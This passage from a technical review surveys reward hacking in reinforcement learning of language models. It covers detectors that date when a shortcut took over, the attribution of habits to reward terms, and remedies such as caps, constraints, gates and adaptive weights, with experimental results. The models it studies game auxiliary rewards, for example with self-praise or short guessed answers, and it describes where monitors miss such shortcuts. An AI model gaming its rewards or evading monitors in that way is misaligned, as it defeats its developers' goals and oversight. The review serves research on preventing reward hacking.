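They then tested whether a detector could find the onset without access to the bonus. Their detector is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, measures it with small programs and narrows down the step at which it began. They compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that read three examples, including the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced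 steps.

| Detector | Average error in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 45 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 46 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 70 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 72 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also saw scores | 100 | 3 |

The errors reported for the fixed monitors cover only the three runs in which they raised an alarm. Access to the scores didn't help them, possibly because a single polite or well-organised answer looks harmless. This kind of shortcut becomes visible when the same closing phrase recurs across many answers.

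The format run accounted for more than two thirds of the best detector's total error. On the other five runs, the detector was off by about eight steps on average. Its specialised procedure made it more accurate overall than Claude Code with the same underlying model, but Claude Code was closer on the format run.

These error rates don't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained a planted shortcut that the model had exploited, and the comparison excluded the two runs where no takeover occurred. The detectors also worked on finished logs, so they could use later answers to date the onset. An agent watching a live run at step 120 would have much less evidence. Claude Code raised no alarm in some of its repeated trials, and the averages exclude those trials.

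### Tracing a habit to a reward term

Knowing when a trait first appeared doesn't show which part of the reward caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework on several training set-ups and models. They aim to replace competing verbal explanations of a trait's growth with comparable quantities, and then to correct the pressure responsible instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

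The replicator equation already allows a simple calculation of this kind. Under it, the share of answers with a trait t grows at the rate Cov(t, R). Since R is a sum of terms, the rate splits into one part for each:

Cov(t, R) = Cov(t, w₁r₁) + … + Cov(t, wₙrₙ)

Suppose 20% of answers to a prompt contain the word "goblin", and 50% of those are correct, compared with 60% of the others. A style reward averages 0.8 for answers with the word and 0.4 for those without it. Correctness has a weight of 1 and style has a weight of 0.5. Because an answer either contains the word or doesn't, the covariance between the word and each weighted reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times the difference in that reward's average between the two groups. Correctness therefore contributes 0.16 × (−0.1) = −0.016, and style contributes 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.032. The style term outweighs the correctness term, so the word spreads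 at a rate of 0.016.

OpenAI's goblin audit checked whether answers with creature words scored higher than answers without them. A positive covariance between a word and the score doesn't prove that the term rewards the word itself. The style judge may give higher scores to playful answers, which may happen to contain goblins. Editing the word out of an answer and scoring it again shows whether the word itself affects the score. If the score stays the same, the term will still reward whatever accompanies goblins, even after they are removed from the training data.

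This simple version also treats every prompt separately, so it can't account for a habit that spreads from other prompts, as the goblins did outside the Nerdy personality.

### When nobody can measure the true goal

Most of these checks show which term is driving the policy. To decide whether that is harmful, developers need a way to measure the goal that the policy isn't exploiting. In mathematics, they can usually compare the policy's answer with a known one. For essays, advice and conversation, the judge's score combines real quality with the judge's biases and noise. If the score rises by 0.2, developers can't tell from the score alone how much of the increase comes from better quality.

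Wang and colleagues could separate the bias from the "clean" score only because they had planted the bias themselves. Even the "clean" score came from a language model whose preferences were unknown. A second judge may also miss the problem. On the instruction-following task, training with the self-praise bonus produced a model that scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without it. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model chooses between answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. They suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same habits that the planted bias had taught.

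Drift probes don't need a measure of the goal, but they only rank the terms against each other. If every term has a shortcut, the probes still rank the one that moved the policy least first. Plots of separate terms also don't show a collapse in true quality if none of the terms measures it.

People can rate a small set of answers to check whether quality has fallen, provided the ratings never enter the reward and the raters don't know which version of the model wrote each answer. Small samples reveal only large declines. Suppose the share of good answers falls from 60% to 50%. With 100 rated answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the fall. With 400 from each, it is about 3.5 points, and the fall would usually be detectable. Rating that many answers from every saved copy of the model is expensive, so it makes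 sense to rate only the copies from just before and after the step where the other checks first showed a change.

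## Limiting a term: caps, gates, constraints and changing weights

A developer who finds that an auxiliary term dominates can delete it or, since it usually serves a purpose, keep it and limit its effect. Potential functions do this for bonuses within an episode, and normalising each term separately removes differences in scale. Other methods cap a term's size, hold it at a chosen level, make it depend on the primary term, or change its weight during training.

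### Caps on the total

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests capping rewards, but warns that the cap may have to apply to the total instead of each step. The earlier example of an agent that earns 1 point per ten-step lap shows why. With a discount factor of 0.999, circling forever is worth 99.6 and going straight to the goal is worth 49.1. Capping the bonus at 1 point per step changes neither figure. If the bonus is capped at 10 points per episode, the best policy is to make ten laps and then go to the goal, which is worth 53.9. The agent then finishes the task, but wastes 100 steps on laps first.

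A cap doesn't help when the shortcut yields an ordinary amount of reward, as with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes. It also doesn't prevent a term from coming to dominate the objective during training. Each auxiliary reward in Li and colleagues' experiments had a maximum of 1, and the policy learned to earn that maximum in nearly every rollout.

### Rewards that level off

Caps have worked better against another problem, a policy that pushes a learned score far beyond the range in which the score means anything. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied this in training from human feedback, where a reward model predicts which answers people would prefer. They replace its score r with

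R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt. The result can be read as the probability that the reward model prefers the new answer to the reference. Raising the score from 0 to 2 points above the reference adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 10 points above adds less than 0.01. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to improve at first and almost none to chase extreme scores.

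Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained model's answers against those from before reinforcement learning. The table gives length-corrected win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
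| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved. If the mean follows the policy's recent scores, the ceiling rises with them. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce reward hacking, but a fixed ceiling isn't always enough. A sigmoid that started flat and then rose abruptly also led to reward hacking later in training.

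This is good evidence for bounded rewards in PPO, but weaker evidence about dominance, because the experiments used a single score and so had no auxiliary term that could take over from a primary one. Part of the benefit came from making PPO's second network easier to train. Fu and colleagues saw a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no such network.

For rewards of 0 or 1, a levelling-off transform can have no effect under GRPO. Li and colleagues summed the log-sigmoids of two rewards, log σ(4(r − 0.5)), where σ is the sigmoid function. This gives −0.13 for a success and −2.13 for a failure, so a success on either reward is worth exactly 2 more than a failure. The new total is the old sum doubled and shifted, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes. The results matched those of the plain sum to within noise.

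A KL penalty is another general limit, because it restrains the whole policy. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, raising its strength from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but raised the win rate. Li and colleagues found no strength that usefully limited brevity. At 0.01 the model still collapsed into guessing, and at 1 it barely learned anything, but they didn't test the values in between.

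### One ceiling for every prompt

The right ceiling may differ between prompts. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about text-to-image models in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. Suppose that, without exploiting the scorer, a model can reach at most 0.6 on one prompt and 0.95 on another. With a shared ceiling of 0.8, it can go from 0.6 to 0.8 on the first prompt only by exploiting the scorer, and it gets no extra reward for improving beyond 0.8 on the second.

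Ba and colleagues argue that a shared target can cause reward hacking. Their argument applies better to a real ceiling than to the loss they analyse. That loss subtracts the total reward from a constant, and changing the constant doesn't change the direction of any update.

The remedy gives each prompt its own targets. It generates several images for a prompt and uses as targets those on the Pareto frontier, where no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on one. Training then moves the other images towards the frontier. If a reward model shows early signs of failure, a vision-language model removes it from the objective and training resumes from an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the resulting images nearly 80% of the time.

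But the frontier doesn't protect a primary term. A short wrong answer and a long correct one can both be on it, since each beats the other on one reward. Li and colleagues adapted the method to language models by rewarding answers for being close to the frontier, and accuracy collapsed in all four of their mathematics settings with Qwen models. Their version left out much of the original image method, including the removal of failing rewards, so it doesn't test that method.

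### Constraints

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can choose a level. For example, the objective might be to maximise correctness while keeping at least half the answers short. The usual method gives the constrained term an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

R = r_P + λr_A

λ ← max(0, λ + α(τ − average r_A))

Here r_P is the primary reward, r_A is the auxiliary reward, τ is the required level and α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the auxiliary average is below τ and falls when it is above. The novelty method described earlier uses the same idea, giving the task more weight when the agent does worse than a task-only policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a general form in which some terms keep fixed weights and each constrained term has its own multiplier.

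In 2024, Moskovitz and colleagues applied constraints to over-optimised reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes their method as first finding the score beyond which raising a reward makes a more trusted evaluation worse. Training then uses multipliers to raise each reward to that score and hold it there. The original method used tanh, a smooth function, to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. The 2025 paper used clipping instead because tanh made the multipliers slow to react, so they stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraints.

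Slow reactions are especially harmful when a shortcut spreads quickly. Li and colleagues tested a version of the method with τ at 0.5, α at 0.05 and an initial multiplier of 0.5. Before training, only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short, so the multiplier rose at first and encouraged brevity. Once nearly all answers were short, the multiplier fell by 0.025 per update and reached zero within about 20 updates. The model then trained on correctness alone but never recovered, ending with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.140, compared with 0.481 for training on correctness from the start.

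This is some of the clearest evidence that behavior caused by a dominant reward term can continue after that term no longer counts toward the objective. The brevity reward had zero weight by then, so the model probably kept guessing because it almost never wrote a full solution to learn from.

The result is weaker evidence against the original method because Li and colleagues' constraint set a minimum level for the auxiliary reward. Once the policy passed that level, the multiplier could fall to zero but couldn't turn the reward into a penalty. A multiplier that can go as low as −1 could push the term back down. The constraint also did better in one setting, where two Llama models trained with the brevity reward kept more than 60% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for training on correctness alone. These models had started at 50–55%, so many more of their groups contained correct answers from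 the beginning.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a different objection, that the usual guarantees for this method hold only on average. If a policy writes only short answers in one round and only long ones in the next, it meets a 50% target on average without ever meeting it in any single round. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when a cost exceeds its limit:

penalty = λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

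A fixed λ can't lag behind the policy as an adaptive multiplier can. But it must be large enough that breaking the limit never adds more reward than the penalty removes. The penalty also depends on an average over prompts, so a 2% limit on harmful answers would still allow a policy that is always harmful to 2% of users.

### Gates

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for an auxiliary term only when the answer earns the primary one. It uses the short probe runs described earlier to choose the primary term, or anchor. The reward is then

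R = r_P × (1 + λr_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the auxiliary term matters. With several auxiliary terms, λr_A and λ become sums over them. The table compares the gate, with λ at 1, to two simpler rules.

| Answer | Sum | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the gate, a short wrong answer earns the lowest possible reward, so its reward can never exceed its group's mean. GRPO divides the difference from that mean by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a small auxiliary weight, but the division can't make such an answer's advantage positive.

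Li and colleagues' second theorem uses the earlier three-action model, with compatibility η and primary success rate ρ. If η is below 1 and ρ is above 0, the probability of solving goes to 1 under the gate. This holds for any positive λ and any starting policy that gives all three actions a nonzero probability.

The proof is the same as the first theorem's, with the roles of being brief and solving swapped. Under the same random draws, both earn 1 with probability η. Otherwise, being brief earns nothing, while solving earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ. Solving therefore never earns less than being brief, and on average it earns (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ) more. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, being brief averages 0.10 and solving averages 0.505. From the starting point where the plain sum led to a takeover after 10,235 updates, the gate brings solving to 99% in 395 updates.

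The theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens quickly. With η at 0.95, ρ at 0.1 and a start that favours brevity, the same calculation takes 1.2 million updates.

### What the gate achieved

The gate kept most of the accuracy that the other rules lost. The table shows pass@4 on mathematics.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness alone | Constraint | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
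| Short answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.453 |
| Short answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.222 | 0.219 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.035 | 0.387 | 0.494 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.634 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the smaller model's answers were 33% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and the larger model's were 44% shorter. The share of answers that were both correct and short rose from 4.3% to 16.4% for the smaller model and from 11.8% to 33.2% for the larger one. The reward for negative answers had almost no effect, which is the right outcome because it conflicts with correctness on about 95% of the problems.

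Rewarding brevity still lowered the larger model's accuracy on single attempts, to 43.8% compared with 50.3% for training on correctness alone. The smaller model's short wrong answers rose from about 7% to 39% of all its answers, although the gate gives them no reward. The outcome of a short attempt isn't known in advance, so training a model to be brief on problems it can solve also makes it brief on problems it can't.

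The exact value of λ mattered little, with the smaller model's accuracy staying between 25.4% and 28.2% for values from 0.25 to 4. In programming, pass@4 with the gate was within about three points of pass@4 with correctness alone in every setting, and the gate's programs ran 11–15% faster on average with the 60-millisecond reward. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 66.3% accuracy with the gate and the brevity reward, compared with 57.9% for the sum and 70.8% for correctness alone.

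The gate's advantage was much smaller for the Llama models with the brevity reward. The gate reached 65.7% and 62.7%, but the constraint also stayed above 60% on both models, so the gate isn't clearly better when a model already solves half the problems.

### Why taking the minimum failed

The minimum also gives nothing for a short wrong answer, yet it did almost as badly as the sum in three of the four settings. As the first table shows, it gives nothing for a long correct answer either. Before training, fewer than 1% of answers were both correct and short, so nearly every genuine solution earned nothing. Nine-token guesses were sometimes right, and these soon became the main answers left to reinforce. In the three-action model, being brief and solving each earn the minimum reward term with probability η, so this reward does not favor solving.

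Taking the minimum of the two rewards has another weakness when one of them is for negative answers. An answer can earn both rewards only if the problem has a negative solution, so the model learned only from those few problems. The minimum never rewards a wrong negative answer, but these problems all taught the model that negative answers succeed. Qwen3-1.7B learned more slowly but didn't collapse, while Qwen3-4B ended up giving negative answers 76% of the time.

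Cheng and colleagues had more success taking the minimum across the steps of a solution, because a correct solution needs every step to be sound but doesn't need to be short or negative.

### Where a gate is the wrong tool

A gate requires one term to have clear priority, so it can't settle a conflict between two primary goals, such as helpfulness and safety. It also has no protection against errors in its anchor. If the correctness check accepts wrong answers, the gate rewards short wrong answers as well. Finding the anchor requires a probe run for each term, unless the designer already knows which term is primary.

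The theory covers only rewards of 0 or 1. With a graded primary reward, the auxiliary term can outweigh real quality again. If λ is 1, a long essay with a quality score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.45, while a short one with a score of 0.6 gets 0.6. The short essay gets the higher reward whenever its quality is more than 1/(1 + λ) of the long one's, so λ has to be small for large differences in quality to outweigh length.

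Gates also don't suit terms meant to help a policy reach its first success. If a coding model never fixes the bug, a gated bonus for running the tests never applies, and every rollout still scores zero.

### Weights that follow the scores

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but recalculate its weights during training. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, keeps running estimates of each term's mean μᵢ, standard deviation σᵢ and recent change Δᵢ, then calculates three factors:

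- Sᵢ = log(1 + exp(5(μ̄ − μᵢ))), which is large if the term is below μ̄, the average of all the means
- Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ, which is large if the term varies a lot for its size
- Pᵢ = log(1 + exp(−5Δᵢ)), which is large if the term is falling

Each weight is proportional to the product SᵢVᵢPᵢ, and the weights average 1. The constants are the default settings.

In the run that collapsed under equal weights, accuracy had fallen to 0.09 by step 40. If format and length were both at 0.94, every score was 0 or 1 and nothing was changing, accuracy would get a weight of 2.87 and the other two would get 0.06 each. A well-formatted wrong answer within the length limit would earn 0.13 instead of the 2 it earns under equal weights, and a correct answer that missed both other rewards would earn 2.87 instead of 1. An easy term loses weight as it grows, which lowers its loop gain.

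The timing of the change probably matters, because in a group with no correct answers, GRPO's normalisation can restore the influence of a term weighted at only 0.06. The method therefore has to change the weights while correct answers still appear in most groups. By default it updates them at every step.

The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's results in percent. Accuracy and format are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

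| Training | Accuracy | Format | MATH accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 86.4 | 26.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 72.0 | 6.8 |
| Accuracy weighted 2:1 over each other term | 45.9 | 97.2 | 80.2 | 12.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 86.6 | 32.0 |

Adaptive weights prevented the collapse, but much of their 23-point gain over equal weights came from avoiding the loss of accuracy that equal weights caused. Compared with the untrained model, average accuracy rose by less than five points, with the improvement mainly on harder tests and practically no change on MATH.

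Format compliance fell because some long solutions to hard problems reached the length limit unfinished. If the designer valued accuracy, format and length equally, the fixed weights did better, averaging 75.4 across the three scores against 66.8 for the adaptive method. The adaptive method improves the model only if accuracy should count for more than it did in the original formula.

The main comparison also lacks a run trained on accuracy alone. In the example above, the adaptive weights nearly switch off the auxiliary terms, and such a run would show whether adapting the weights achieves anything more. The gains were smaller with methods that hadn't collapsed under equal weights. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.2% with GDPO and from 54.3% to 57.8% with PPO.

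Results on other tasks suggest that raising accuracy doesn't always lower the other terms. DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.6% with almost no loss in format. On the ELI5 questions, where equal weights had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's correctness to 14.8, adaptive weights raised it to 65.3 and also improved citations. Qwen3-4B reached only 23.5 on the same questions, so it would be worth having people check whether Llama's answers really improved that much.

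The formulas don't account for which term is primary, so they could be harmful. Suppose 31% of answers are correct and 4% earn a reward for being negative. The negative-answer term is lower and more variable, so it would get about six times the weight of correctness. Nobody seems to have tested this case. Yuan and colleagues allow a fixed preference to multiply the adaptive weights, but to use it here, the designer would have to know that the lower-scoring term is undesirable.

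Changing weights at random is less reliable. Li and colleagues tested a method that ignores the auxiliary term in half of the groups. It kept Qwen3-4B from collapsing with the negative-answer reward but failed in the other three mathematics settings.

### Adding terms in stages

A designer can also leave the auxiliary terms out until the policy has learned the task. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, did this at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, using two stages:

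- Stage 1: R = r_base
- Stage 2: R = r_base + w × r_aux

The base reward covers the task, including any bonuses that help the agent learn it. The program moves to the second stage once the value network's estimates for the policy's chosen actions have stayed above a set threshold for 20 steps in a row. It stores both rewards for every past action, so it can reuse early experience in the second stage.

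The method was tested on 15 simulated control tasks with an added penalty for large actions. The task reward was at most 1 per step. With two controls that each range from −1 to 1 and a penalty weight of 1, an untrained policy choosing actions at random would lose an average of 1 point per step to the penalty. This is as much as perfect performance could earn, so an agent that hasn't yet learned the task can score better by keeping still.

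Staging did as well as or better than training on the full reward in almost every task. It helped most where the penalty had kept full-reward training from learning the task at all, as in some of the running tasks. It made little difference when the task favoured small actions, or when the agent couldn't learn the task even without the penalty. In a robot navigation test with rewards for speed, smoothness and staying near a planned path, the staged versions also reached the goal more often, especially when the auxiliary rewards had large weights.

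Resetting the network at the start of the second stage removed much of the benefit on the control tasks, so the benefit seems to come from starting with a network already trained on the task. Introducing the auxiliary terms gradually worked no better than adding them all at once. These results come from four runs per setting. Freitag and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of truck driving that found a three-stage version largely ineffective.

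Staging helps when good behaviour earns the most under the full reward but an untrained policy can't find it. If a shortcut earns more even for a skilled policy, staging only delays the point at which the policy learns the shortcut. A late collapse occurred in one of Li and colleagues' runs, although it used no stages. With the negative-answer reward simply added, their 30-billion-parameter model was as accurate for most of the run as one trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, even though it had already learned the task.

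### When one kind of quality takes over

A single learned score for open-ended writing may combine several kinds of quality, and the policy can raise it by improving only one of them. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. They normalise each dimension separately within a group, then add the results with weights that depend on the prompt.

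They prove that the balanced answer gets the higher advantage if its weighted lead on the other dimensions exceeds the weighted lead of an answer that exploits a single dimension. This is true of any weighted sum, so the proof doesn't show that exploitation will be rare. The more distinctive part is a controller that watches how variation is distributed among the dimensions. If αₗ is dimension l's share of the variance, the controller measures drift as the KL divergence between the current shares and the initial ones. Above a threshold, it multiplies each dimension's weight by

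(initial αₗ / current αₗ)^g

where g is between 0 and 1, rescales these multipliers to average 1, and strengthens the KL penalty on the policy.

Suppose the three shares start equal and later become 80%, 10% and 10%. With g at 0.5, the first dimension's multiplier falls to 0.45 and the other two rise to 1.27. When the drift falls below the threshold, the multipliers gradually return to 1.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their method for three passes through the data. The trained model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model. Their method reached 44.2% with one dimension, so most of the gain came from using several. The controller added 3.7 points after three passes and 8.7 after five, as runs without it got worse. This is reasonable evidence that the controller helps during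 long training, although the judge was a language model and the experiments used one set of training prompts.

A very low threshold did worse than no controller because it also held back useful changes. Umer and colleagues don't prove that the controller settles, and they warn that bad settings could make it oscillate. The controller may also react in the wrong direction once one dimension has fully taken over. If every answer already scores the maximum on that dimension, its share of the variance is close to zero, so the controller would raise the dimension's weight.

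### Matching the remedy to the loop

All these methods limit a term within an episode or a training run. They can reduce the influence of user ratings or a model's own votes, but they don't stop a policy from changing those signals. Preventing this requires data from outside the loop, such as randomised recommendations or labels fixed before training.

| Remedy | Loop it can break | Where it fails |
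|---|---|---|
| Cap on total reward | Collecting a bonus repeatedly within an episode | The agent still collects up to the cap |
| Reward that levels off | Pushing a learned score ever higher during training | It can have no effect on rewards of 0 or 1 under GRPO |
| Constraint with a multiplier | Growth of a term past a chosen level during training | The multiplier reacts after the shortcut has spread |
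| Gate | Spread of answers that earn only the auxiliary term | The primary term is graded, unreliable or never earned |
| Adaptive weights | Growth of easy terms during training | A harmful term lags behind and gains weight |
| Staged terms | Early lead of an easy term over an unlearned task | The shortcut earns more even for a skilled policy |
| Drift controller | Concentration on one dimension of quality | The dimension has saturated and no longer varies |
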